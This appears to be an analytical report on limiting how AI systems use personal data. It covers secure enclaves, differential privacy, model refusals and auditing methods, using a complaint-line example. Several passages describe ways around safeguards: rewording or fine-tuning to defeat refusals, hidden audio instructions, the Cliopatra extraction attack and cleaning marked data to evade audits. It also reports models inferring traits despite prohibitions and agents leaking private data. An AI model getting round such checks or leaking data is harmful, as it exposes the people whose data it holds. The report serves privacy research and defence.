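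The security firm Trail of Bits called the design exceptional in *PCC* (2024) but noted that Apple's servers still need the data unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data cannot yet handle large language models, so the protection depends on the hardware and software around the model. Enclave hardware can have weaknesses that expose data to someone with physical or privileged access. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) announces that some requests will run on Google's servers. Because of such weaknesses, it requires that researchers be able to check the surrounding software as well, and that two independent suppliers vouch for critical components.

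Google built a sealed system for a different task, learning how people in general use its products. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) introduced the system with the example of finding words that many people have begun to type. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits. According to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), a separate key service, also in an enclave, unlocks the data only for those steps. The program adds up many people's data, adds noise to the totals, and releases only the noisy totals. InfoQ (2025) reports that the code is open source and that a public ledger records the software and cryptographic proofs so that outsiders can audit them.

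### What attestation can and cannot fix in place

An attestation identifies a program exactly, but how much this reveals about the use of the data depends on the program. The code of a word counter shows everything it can compute from the data and every kind of result it can produce. A general-purpose model receives its task later, as ordinary input, so the attestation is the same whether someone asks for a summary or a diagnosis.

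Apple's service avoids this problem because the person whose data it processes also sends the request and receives the answer. Its servers may use data "exclusively for the purpose of fulfilling the user's request". On a complaint line, the operator would write the request and receive the answer. If the operator rented a sealed model from an AI company, the enclave would keep the AI company from reading the call, but the operator could still ask the model whether the caller seemed depressed.

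The operator could put the instruction inside the attested program. Changing a word of it would then change the attestation, and the customer's phone would refuse to connect. A free-form summary might still include remarks about her state of mind, so the program would also have to restrict its output, for instance to one of twelve complaint categories. An output with few possible values can reveal only a limited amount.

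If the operator writes the phone app that does the check, it can make the app accept any program. The check is more reliable if it is built into the phone's operating system or a web browser, although the customer then has to trust Apple or Google. An attestation also covers only the data that go into the enclave, so the operator could still record the same call on an ordinary server outside it.

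Google has since put a language model inside its own sealed system. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes using it to study how people use Recorder, a voice-recording app. Tandon (2026), in a talk with the same title, calls the models that interpret people's raw data inside the enclave "Data Experts". The slides, on the USENIX site, show that totals leave the enclave only if they meet conditions for anonymity.

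A general model is acceptable here because the anonymity guarantee does not depend on what the model infers. Google Research states that the guarantee holds "regardless of what query an analyst runs". It strongly protects anonymity but only weakly limits purpose. An analyst could in principle have the model judge whether each speaker sounds depressed and receive an accurate count without learning about any one person. A user who objected to the question itself would have to rely on Google's choice of questions, or on researchers noticing the question in the published steps.

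Neither company's design suits complaint handling well. The operator needs an answer about a named customer, usually in sentences, and can't use a noisy total to decide whether to refund her.

### What noise adds

The noise in Google's totals provides differential privacy, and adding it in one place reduces accuracy far less than having each phone randomise its own answer. Phones could keep the likelihood ratio at the earlier limit of about 1.8 by sending the correct routing label only 64% of the time, but an estimate of the number of billing complaints among a million calls would then typically be off by about 1,700. A trusted program that saw the true labels and added noise to the total could meet the same limit with an error of two or three calls. The enclave can serve as that program.

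The limits multiply when a provider releases more results about the same people. Ten statistics, each limited to a ratio of 1.8, allow a combined ratio of up to 357. The provider therefore has to cap the total, and an attested program can enforce the cap without relying on analysts to restrain themselves.

Removing names from summaries is a weaker protection than differential privacy. Anthropic's Clio uses AI to summarise how people use the company's models, with several layers of protection but no differential privacy. *Research highlight* (Ted), a post on a privacy researcher's blog, discusses Cliopatra, an attack that extracted private information from such summaries. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) proposes grouping conversations and extracting keywords with differential privacy before a language model writes the summaries,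 so the guarantee covers the whole process.

Differential privacy guarantees that including one person's data makes almost no difference to the statistics, but it does not protect her from what a provider learns about people like her. Suppose the operator's noisy statistics show that three in four customers who call late at night about overdue bills accept the first offer. A sales agent can use this pattern against the next such caller without violating the guarantee, even if none of her own calls were in the data.

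### Deleting early

Deletion limits future purposes more simply than a label does, because nobody can reuse a recording that no longer exists. Singapore's 25-day limit on contact records worked this way. Apple's service goes further by keeping nothing after it returns the answer.

Short retention periods do little to prevent inferences made soon after recording. Budapest Bank ran its emotion program every night, so a one-week limit on recordings would not have affected it, and a score can be kept after the recording is deleted. Labels help because they connect a recording to every table and model derived from it. Without them, even an organisation that wants to delete someone's data may not know where all of it is.

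Customers usually cannot check that a provider has deleted anything. In an enclave, the deletion is part of the attested code, and researchers can test it. On ordinary servers, customers have to take the provider's word for it, and legitimate backups may survive for months. While an operator keeps calls in case of a dispute, labels or access rules have to limit how they are used.

### Putting the purpose on the model

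Trained models are the hardest remnant to deal with. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that a model should have its own purpose limit. In their example, researchers at a public university hospital train a model to predict depression or anxiety disorders from speech. Psychiatric patients volunteer their recordings and medical records because they want diagnosis to improve. The hospital anonymises the data and trains the model so that nobody can recover a patient's details from it.

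An insurance company then buys the model and runs it on applicants who call its hotline. The GDPR does not restrict the sale, because an anonymous model is not personal data. It does apply when the insurer scores an applicant, but the insurer can refuse to consider her application unless she consents. The insurer might also build the model into a larger risk calculation that never displays or stores a diagnosis. The hospital could instead share its anonymised recordings for the insurer to train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite the UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised datasets with insurers.

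Under one proposal, an organisation could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. Anyone training a model on a dataset would have to be able to prove what those purposes were, even if the data are now anonymous. Before training, developers would also have to assess how others might misuse the model, and register it with a public authority if they found a high-risk use.

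The proposal's main attraction is that it applies before anyone uses the model on a caller. Callers rarely learn that a company has scored their voices, so they seldom complain. Under these rules an insurer would break the law by acquiring the hospital's model for risk assessment, and an acquisition leaves a contract, a payment and a file that a regulator can find. The rules also protect people who never gave the hospital any data, whereas ordinary purpose limitation protects mainly those who did.

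A hospital could try to get the same result through a licence that forbids insurance use. But the hospital would have to discover any breach and pay to sue, and the licence may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party. A university that needs money could also agree to allow insurance use. The legal rule would remove that choice, though a regulator would find it just as hard to detect a hidden copy.

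Open weights, the published numbers that make up a model, are a more serious problem because anyone can run the model on their own computers and nobody can recall the copies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI at the point of use, 15 of which rest on technology already in commercial use. *Fine-tuning*, or brief further training on new examples, removes the controls built into a model, though controls on the platform that hosts it can survive. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and treats models run on people's own hardware as a limit on what his ratings cover.

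Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that published models are hard to control. For high-risk models, the authority they propose could refuse permission to publish and require *hosted access*, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and answers requests from approved users. Hosting would let the hospital turn the insurer away and keep records of who used the model, though an approved clinic could still send recordings on an insurer's behalf.

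Their rules suit a model built for one task better than a general-purpose one. People wrote the text used to train a large language model for many different reasons, so it is hard to say which purposes should carry over to the developer. A declared purpose of "general assistance" would permit almost anything, while a strict reading of the writers' purposes would forbid the model altogether. An insurer may also no longer need the hospital's model if a general audio model can attempt the same estimate, however unreliably. Strict limits could block uses that many of the volunteers would welcome, such as another hospital adapting the depression model to detect early dementia.

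### Limiting what an agent does

An *AI agent* is a model that acts through other software, for example by sending emails or making payments. Its actions pass through points that a program can guard, which makes them easier to tie to a purpose than its inferences. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify such a guard. On the complaint line it would work as follows:

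1. A trusted record sets out the request and its limits, such as a refund of up to £40 on a disputed bill.
2. The agent proposes one complete action, for example paying £38.50 to a particular account.
3. A checker compares the action with the record and with two sets of rules. The operator's day-to-day rules can add conditions to its basic policy but cannot weaken it.
4. The checker also demands evidence, such as proof of the overcharge. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence leads to a refusal.
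5. If everything passes, the system can issue a permission for that exact action, which the agent can use once.

A permission for the refund would not let the agent change the amount or send the transcript to the sales team. Wu and colleagues tested a small version of this system for financial transfers. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks gave the specified result. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but they did not involve a real agent working for a real company.

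Wu and colleagues state that the design cannot establish whether the record reflects what the person wanted, whether the evidence is true, or whether the agent could take the same action by another route. The operator would also write the record and both sets of rules. If the operator listed "assess the caller's mood" as part of handling complaints, the checker would enforce that just as it enforces the refund limit.

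An agent also needs no permission to draw a conclusion, such as that a caller is depressed, because doing so changes nothing outside the model. The conclusion can still influence an action that the rules allow. An agent authorized to refund up to £40 could offer only £15 to callers who sound too tired to argue, and every refund would be permitted.

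## Making the model refuse or ignore an inference

A purpose label could not stop the support tool from looking for signs of depression, because the tool had permission to read the transcript. But if an employee asked whether the caller seemed depressed, the model inside the tool could reply that it does not make such judgements and then write the summary as usual.

### Who can remove the limit

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding refusals during *post-training*, the stage after the main training. An operator cannot undo this training by editing the model's instructions, though it may find wording that gets round the refusal. It can undo the training by fine-tuning the model, if the developer allows that or has published the weights. Fine-tuning can also weaken a refusal by accident. *Capable but Careless* (2026) cites evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless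 data can make a model handle privacy worse, so an operator that fine-tuned a model on its refund rules might lose a limit it relied on.

The operator can instead write the limit into the instructions that accompany every request, such as "Do not comment on the caller's mood or health." Developers train models to rank instructions by who wrote them. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), a report on the models' safety tests, ranks the platform's messages above those of the business building on the model, and the business's above the user's. When a business's message conflicted with a user's, o3 followed the higher-ranked one 86% of the time and o4-mini 75%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% on a newer test of users trying to override higher-ranking instructions. The operator's rule should therefore hold against nearly any employee who types a forbidden question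 into the support tool, but the manager who wrote the rule can delete it without telling the caller.

A separate program can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. Whoever hosts the model controls the filter, so an operator that rents a model usually cannot switch it off, while one that runs the model on its own computers can. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a filter that compares the model's synthetic voice with a list of approved voices and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation.

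Filtering works well there because the approved voices form a fixed list, but an inference is harder to spot. If the model marks a call "high priority", a filter cannot detect whether it based that on the disputed sum or on the anger in the caller's voice. *Loose Lips* (2026) notes that filters which look only at content miss disclosures that are wrong only in their context. For example, "She was in hospital when the bill came" is appropriate in a note to the complaints team but not in one to the sales team.

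### Developers' tests on voices and faces

GPT-4o processes speech directly, without transcribing it first, so OpenAI had to decide which questions about a speaker it should answer. The company defined an *ungrounded inference* as one that the audio alone cannot support, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion, occupation or criminal history, and trained the model to refuse such questions. For *sensitive trait attribution*, which covers traits a voice could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality, the model should answer cautiously, for instance by saying the speaker sounds British. It should also refuse to identify people by their voices, except when the words give the answer, as in a famous quotation.

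In 2025 OpenAI published similar tests of o3 and o4-mini on photographs. They included adversarial requests, which testers word to get past a refusal. The table shows how often each model behaved as OpenAI intended.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Voice: refuses to identify the speaker | Early GPT-4o, 83% | Released GPT-4o, 98% |
| Voice: identifies the source of a famous quotation | Early GPT-4o, 70% | Released GPT-4o, 83% |
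| Voice: refuses or hedges correctly on traits | Early GPT-4o, 60% | Released GPT-4o, 84% |
| Photograph, adversarial: refuses to identify the person | o1, 77% | o3, 95%; o4-mini, 88% |
| Photograph, adversarial: refuses ungrounded inferences | o1, 82% | o3, 92%; o4-mini, 81% |

With ordinary requests, o3 and o4-mini refused at least 95% of the time on both photograph tests. They refused less often under adversarial wording, and this matters more for purpose limitation because an operator that wants an answer can keep rewording the question.

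The 84% for traits counts refusals and cautious answers together, so it does not show how often GPT-4o guessed when it should not have. OpenAI also made many of its voice tests from synthetic speech. Complaint calls have background noise, overlapping speakers and different intonation, all of which OpenAI warns could change the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's rule depends on whether a voice can support an inference, not on whether the declared purpose needs it. GPT-4o would describe the caller's accent even though it is irrelevant to a billing dispute. The card's examples of both categories also omit illness and emotion, which may help explain why an audio version of GPT-4o seldom refused the health questions in the HearSay tests. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) showed that GPT-4o could infer a speaker's identity, sex and emotional state from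 the voice despite an explicit prohibition.

Newer system cards give less detail on this point. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), on its latest voice models, describes testers trying to make the models identify speakers and sensitive traits, but gives no scores for either. It does score responses on personal data, where the larger model rose from 90% to 97% on synthetic prompts and stayed at 96% on difficult recordings from users who had agreed to share them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) has no such scores and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its safety policies. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions a suite of multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance, and describes the model's overall performance as comparable to Sonnet 4.6's.

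The developers may have dropped these scores because their models now nearly always pass. They may also have put their effort elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, used its early findings on GPT-Live to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. An operator choosing a voice model today cannot tell from the cards which explanation applies.

### Training assistants to share only what fits

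Having a model refuse a list of questions does not help when a fact is appropriate to share with one recipient but not with another. Researchers have therefore begun testing whether models can follow contextual integrity, mostly with assistants that handle someone's email, calendar and documents.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, gave 12 such agents 936 tasks. In one, a recruiter asked for an update to be sent to a hiring manager, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra included the candidate's background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and rose by 4 to 19 percentage points when the agents repeated each task five times. Credit card details leaked 17% of the time and personal preferences 85%. The agents protected information that looked secret much better than information that was merely out of place, such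 as a caller's passing remark about her marriage.

These rates come from a stress test in which the researchers worded instructions to invite protected information without asking for it, for example by requesting a self-contained briefing. Language models judged what counted as inappropriate, although a fact counted as protected only if all the judges agreed. But managers do ask for self-contained briefings, and other tests found similar problems. In *Capable but Careless*, 12 of 15 leading agents failed more than half of the scenarios, and the agents that completed the most tasks were among the worst. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations between two people played by language models, one of whom wanted private information from the other. The models gave it to people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also to people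 who were not entitled to it.

*It Takes Two* (2026) tries to train the problem away, and starts from a precise definition of success. Let T be the task, A the information the task needs, and D everything else the model can see. The ideal model produces each possible answer with the same probability whether or not it has seen D:

P(answer | A, D, T) = P(answer | A, T)

In the complaint line example, D would include the tiredness in the caller's voice. A model that met this condition would offer her the same refund however tired she sounded. The condition is stricter than refusal, because a model that refuses to state an inference can still act on it.

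Training models directly towards this condition made them withhold too much. Removing D shows the model what it may use but not which parts of A it should put in the answer. The method in *It Takes Two* adds explanations:

1. The model writes reasons why each fact in an example should or should not go into the answer, given the correct decisions.
2. One copy of the model sees the reasons for sharing, and another sees the reasons for withholding.
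3. Training moves the model towards answers to which both copies assign a high probability.

The researchers applied this to seven fairly small models. The table gives results for four of them, before and after training. The last column comes from a separate set of tasks in which the model uses software tools.

| Model | Withholds what it should | Includes what the task needs | Does both | Leaks in the separate tasks |
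|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% → 84% | 68% → 62% | 23% → 53% | 47% → 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% → 82% | 53% → 81% | 35% → 66% | 26% → 21% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 62% → 91% | 56% → 57% | 33% → 51% | 26% → 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% → 82% | 75% → 69% | 26% → 57% | 41% → 32% |

Training clearly helps, usually with little loss in task performance. But even the best of the seven models included and withheld what it should in only two thirds of cases, and the gains were smaller on the separate tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also reports that rewarding a model on only about 700 synthetic examples substantially cut inappropriate disclosure on those tasks without making the model less useful. Larger models might do better with either method.

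The training examples in *It Takes Two* came with labels marking which facts the task needed. Real complaints have no such labels, and people would disagree about what some of the labels should be. The researchers also checked only the final answers. A model could pass that check and still write the caller's illness into its reasoning, its memory or a request to another program.

### What a refusal leaves in place

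A model that declines to discuss a caller's mood has still turned her voice into an internal representation. Anyone with access to that representation can train a second program to infer personal attributes from it, as Song and Shmatikov did with tweets. An operator that rents its model usually lacks this access, but it has the recording and can analyze that instead.

An organization whose request is refused can send the recording to other models, and it needs only one that answers. Determined users can also attack the model to get around its refusal. According to Luo and colleagues, research on attacking audio models is well ahead of research on defending them, and attackers can hide instructions in sound as well as in words.

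He, Qi and colleagues also consider controlling how much information passes from the audio to the rest of the model. Transcribing the call first is a crude way to do this, and if the operator does not keep the audio, it is a firmer limit than a refusal.

Refusals are still useful because they stop the easiest form of secondary inference, in which a curious employee adds one sentence to an instruction. An operator that wants depression scores then has to find another model and connect it to its recordings, which takes time and leaves evidence such as contracts and software. Refusals by the most widely used models therefore bring back some of the work that general-purpose models removed.

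### When keeping a promise requires the inference

Some commitments to users depend on inferences that a strict limit would forbid. For example, Meta needs a classifier that recognises conversations about health to keep its promise not to base advertisements on them.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations concern health, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It excludes 45 health conversations, lets 5 through to the advertising system, and excludes about 48 others that the company could have used. A stricter setting would let fewer through but cost more advertising revenue, so the company has a financial reason to choose a lenient one. The classifier also produces a list of people who have talked about their health, which is more sensitive than an advertising profile built from conversations about hiking.

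A company can reduce this risk by running the check, passing on only "use" or "do not use", and deleting the reason. It could also use only conversations that match an approved list of topics, such as hiking or cookery. The classifier would then never need to look for illness, though a conversation about hiking with a bad knee would still match. If the company used no conversations for advertising, it would need no classifier.

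Safety features make this problem harder because they rely on inferences about users. For users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, GPT-6 Astra applies stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and it should not engage in romantic role play. Predicting who is under 18 means assessing adults too. OpenAI also uses *safety context*, which combines warning signs from separate conversations, because a single message often doesn't reveal that someone may harm themselves or others. In GPT-Live, a filter that detects a potentially unsafe exchange can offer support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

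These features arguably breach purpose limitation. Someone who wants help with an essay does not need the provider to estimate her age or state of mind. A deduction that she is suicidal is health data, so the provider needs explicit consent or another exception under Article 9. The exception for protecting a person's vital interests applies only if she is incapable of consenting. Combining signals across conversations also requires storing them, and a stored sign of distress could later interest advertisers, insurers or the police. Adults whom the system mistakes for children lose access to content they may lawfully see.

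The opposing argument is that if a provider states at the outset that its service protects children and people in crisis, recognising them is part of the declared purpose. Even without such a statement, the compatibility test favours the feature in several respects, since the inference is closely linked to the conversation and is meant to benefit the person concerned. A user who writes that she wants to die would probably be more surprised if the assistant ignored it than if it responded. Platforms are also legally required to treat children differently. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. But it does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor, so it does not make age estimation necessary.

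The argument for necessity is strongest when the model recognises distress and responds within the same conversation, because it cannot answer the message properly without understanding it. The argument weakens once the provider stores the signal and carries it into other conversations, because answering an essay question the following week does not require it. OpenAI has a serious reason for doing so, since danger can build up over many messages, but that reason supports only a signal that expires and that only safety systems can read. Age estimates call for similar limits. A user cannot tell from the chat whether the provider applies these limits.

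## Auditing what a provider does with data

Customers cannot tell whether a mobile operator scored their voices or a chat provider kept a record of their distress, but auditors may be able to find out. They can test a service from outside, plant marked records and check whether a model learned from them, inspect the company's files on site, or demand technical evidence of what its computers ran. These methods detect different kinds of misuse, and most need the provider's cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

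### Testing from outside

Auditors without access to a company can give its service inputs that differ in one respect and look for differences in the response. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, did this with Amazon's Echo speakers, without Amazon's help. They set up ten Echos, each with its own Amazon account, browser profile and internet address. Nine represented people with one strong interest, such as fashion, pets, dating or religion, and the tenth was a control. The researchers worked in four steps, leaving out the first two for the control:

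1. *Install.* They gave each speaker the 50 most-reviewed skills (apps for the Echo) in its category, 450 in all.
2. *Speak.* A computer-generated voice said the sample commands that the skills listed.
3. *Record.* A router recorded which companies' servers each speaker contacted, though encryption hid what it sent.
4. *Browse.* A program logged in to each account and visited 200 websites that auction their advertising space through the visitor's browser, where anyone can read the bids.

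Installing the skills made no noticeable difference to the bids. After the speakers had heard commands, the median bid to advertise to each of the nine personas was roughly two to five times the control's, and some bids reached 30 times the control's average. For six of the nine, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the nine comparisons. The advertisements were weaker evidence. Iqbal and colleagues checked 334 by hand and found only a few that matched a persona. A dehumidifier was advertised seven times to the health persona, which had used a skill that reports air quality, and never to the others.

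They also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account. For three accounts, Amazon listed advertising interests, such as "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care" for the fashion persona. Its policies had not clearly disclosed that it used Alexa interactions this way. The researchers' published draft led Amazon to change its Alexa pages to say that it uses these interactions to target advertising, but Amazon did not have to stop doing so.

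A positive result of this kind is good evidence that information about the interactions reached advertisers, because the researchers kept the accounts otherwise alike. Each persona had only one speaker, so a quirk of a single account could explain one result, but it is unlikely to explain six. The study does not show that Amazon analysed anyone's tone of voice, because it tested what the personas did with their speakers and used synthetic voices, which don't express a real speaker's mood.

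A negative result proves much less than a positive one. When the study's researchers had installed the skills but not yet spoken, the bids showed no effect, but Amazon's file on the health persona already listed inferred interests in "Electronics" and "DIY & Tools". Asking Amazon was no more reliable, since the files it supplied listed no advertising interests for five of the six personas with clearly higher bids.

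A consumer group could test the complaint line in the same way. Callers would read the same script in a tired or a brisk voice, chosen at random, and record the refund they were offered. Suppose the operator gave a full refund to 60% of the brisk callers and 45% of the tired ones. With 200 calls of each type, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With 20 of each, it would do so about a third of the time. The group could detect a consistent practice with enough calls, but a customer could not detect it from her own refund alone. The gap would not prove that software was responsible, because human agents also react to tired voices.

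### Planting marked data

Models tend to respond differently to records they were trained on, for example by predicting them with fewer errors. *Membership inference* uses this difference to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. On its own, it gives only weak evidence that the provider trained on the record, because nobody knows how the model would have responded to the record without training on it.

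Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, solve this with a coin toss:

1. The owner makes two versions of each record, both as useful as the original. For a photograph, she can add a faint pattern to one copy and subtract it from the other.
2. She tosses a coin to decide which version to release, and keeps the other secret.
3. When a suspect model appears, she runs membership inference on both versions.
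4. She counts the pairs in which the released version looks more like training data.

If the model never trained on her data, the released version comes out ahead half the time, because only her coin distinguishes it from the other. Suppose it comes out ahead in 65 of 100 pairs. The probability of 65 or more by chance is the probability of at least 65 heads in 100 tosses:

P = Σ C(100, k) / 2^100, for k from 65 to 100, ≈ 0.0018

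This is about 0.2%, or one innocent model in 570. At 60 pairs it would be 2.8%. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the model works, so the accused company cannot dispute it by saying its model is unusual.

An owner who checks the count after every pair and stops at the first lucky streak will accuse innocent companies more often than this. Huang and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which gives a rule for when she may stop and keeps the overall rate of false accusations below a level she chooses, such as 5%. They report that the method works well on image classifiers and on larger models, including Meta's language model Llama 2.

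Detection depends heavily on how much of the training data the auditor marked. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) reran the method with smaller marked shares. The test always detected marked records when they made up 1% of the data. At 0.1%, it succeeded 20% of the time, or 5% when the auditor could see only the model's final label. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag an innocent model just as often. If these figures carried over to an operator training on a million calls, a campaign group would have to plant about 10,000 calls for reliable detection.

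An audit needs fewer records if each record has more versions. *RepoMark* (2025), which applies the idea to computer code, has programmers write several equivalent versions of each file and publish one at random. With ten versions, the published one has a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck, so three first places in a row would happen by luck once in 1,000 times. With two versions, it would take ten first places in a row to reach similar odds.

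Auditors can test a provider more strictly if it cooperates. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), the auditor includes each test record in the training data with 50% probability, then uses the model to guess which ones were included. Differential privacy limits how often she can be right. Suppose the provider claims that no record makes any outcome more than 1.8 times as likely. Her guesses should then be right at most 1.8 / 2.8 of the time on average, or about 64%. If she gets 750 out of 1,000 right, the claim is almost certainly false, but 650 would be consistent with it.

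A provider can also try to hide what it trained on. Huang and colleagues found that stopping training early or using differential privacy weakened detection but made the model much less useful. However, *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) presents AcidWash, a way to clean marked training data that weakens detection and leaves the model useful.

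A positive result shows, with a known chance of error, that someone trained the model on the released records. It does not show why, and some reasons, such as building a program to sort complaints, might be compatible with the declared purpose. A negative result may mean that the provider did not train on the records, that there were too few of them to detect, or that the provider cleaned them first. Outsiders cannot run the test on a model they cannot query, which rules out most of an operator's internal software.

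More importantly for secondary inference, the test detects only training. Using a model to estimate from a transcript whether a caller is depressed does not change the model, so it retains no trace of the call. Budapest Bank could have run its nightly emotion program for years and passed this audit, as long as it never trained a model on the recordings.

### Inspecting the company

Inspectors can look for a one-off inference directly. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection regulators demand any information they need, carry out audits and enter a company's premises. They can read contracts, code and logs, and ask staff why they ran a program. They may also find an internal email stating the purpose, which outside testers can only infer from the system's behaviour.

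Evidence from an inspection can prove that a named company used particular data in a particular way on known dates, which is what a court needs. A clean inspection shows only that inspectors found nothing in the records the company kept and the places they looked. Luck helped lead the Hungarian regulator to Budapest Bank.

Inspectors can also order remedies that an outside researcher cannot. The best-known example in the United States concerns Everalbum, whose photo storage app Ever used face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, alleged that the company switched the feature on automatically for most users, who could not turn it off, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The final settlement (FTC, 2021) required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models it had built from users' pictures.

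According to the FTC's analysis of the order, the company must also obtain consent for every intended use of biometric data before it creates face recognition data from them. The law firm Weil quotes the deletion clause, which covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from the biometric data, and notes that the reporting duties last twenty years. JOLT Digest reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of models an "important course correction". In earlier cases, Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both had kept the algorithms they had developed with the data.

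The FTC has since used the remedy against other companies. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the FTC required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. That year it also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face recognition images and the algorithms developed from them.

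These orders go further than Crisis Text Line's request to Loris, which covered only data. They also remove the profit from misuse, which a fine may not. They suit small, dedicated models best. If a company had mixed a few thousand complaint calls into the training data of a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, "in whole or in part" would literally require it to destroy the model, and a regulator might well hesitate. An operator that used another company's ready-made model to estimate depression would have only the scores to delete.

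### Proving which computation ran

An inspector has to trust a company's logs unless there is a reason to doubt them. Cryptographers are working on evidence that requires less trust. In a *proof of inference*, the provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model's numbers without revealing them. With each reply, it can then supply a proof that the committed model produced that reply from a given input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives one reason for wanting such proofs, which is that users cannot otherwise check whether a router has substituted another model to save money.

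Such proofs are slow to produce because the provider has to account for every step of a very long calculation. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose method that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of one) for a model with 7 billion parameters. A faster system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts at about 0.39 seconds per token.

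Three systems from November 2026 show the current state of provable inference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that runs on a single graphics processor, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents one that leaves a provider's normal software unchanged. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves inference on a much larger model at 70 to 95 times the cost of running it. The three systems use different hardware and prove different things, so their speeds are not directly comparable.

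| System | Model proved | Reported speed | Cost relative to running the model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion numbers (16 billion used per token) | About 111 tokens a second | 70 to 95 times | By default, each proof checks one token |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | Repeated proofs would leak a secret model |
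| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 570 seconds for one reply | About 103 times | By default, tolerates faults in just under half the computation |

Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens, enough for a typical complaint call and its summary, would cost 6.4 cents. Proving a million summaries would cost about $64,000, which a large operator could afford. But the operator would have to use Solberg's whole-number version of the model, because ordinary rounding errors make the original unsuitable for an exact proof. On a standard text, that version and the original had the same top choice for the next token at 86.3% of positions, although related models' scores on two common tests fell by less than two percentage points.

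Spot checks require less computation than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and later opens a small part of it for checking, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model. Song's system records intermediate results while the model runs, which cut throughput by 1% to 13% in tests on a 4-billion-parameter model. It then proves about 1% of the replies. If an operator cheated on 10 replies, a random 1% sample would include at least one of them about 10% of the time. The chance rises to 63% for 100 replies and 95% for 300.

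Trusted hardware avoids the computation needed to generate proofs, but the checker has to trust the chip's maker and its signed attestations. Song cites a measurement in which the secure mode of a common AI chip reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip served 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it served one.

This evidence can help to enforce a purpose. As with an enclave, the operator could fix one narrow instruction in advance and prove that every result on file came from it. But someone has to read the instruction to check that it is narrow. Song's system is designed to hide the provider's instructions, so a valid proof shows that the provider used the instruction it had committed to, but not whether that instruction also tells the model to assess the caller's mood.

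Proofs can cover training too. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves each step of fine-tuning on a committed dataset. Each proof takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. An auditor could then check that the dataset contained no complaint calls. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs only 16 to 131 seconds per test for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but Xia and colleagues explain that such a proof shows how well a finished model performs on the auditor's inputs, not what data the developer trained it on.

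A valid proof establishes that a stated computation took place, but purpose limitation needs evidence that no other computation was run on the data. Song states that his proof concerns whether the provider holds a correct record of the calculation, not what its chips ran. A provider could supply an honest proof for every summary and still send the same transcripts to a second model without proving anything about that use.

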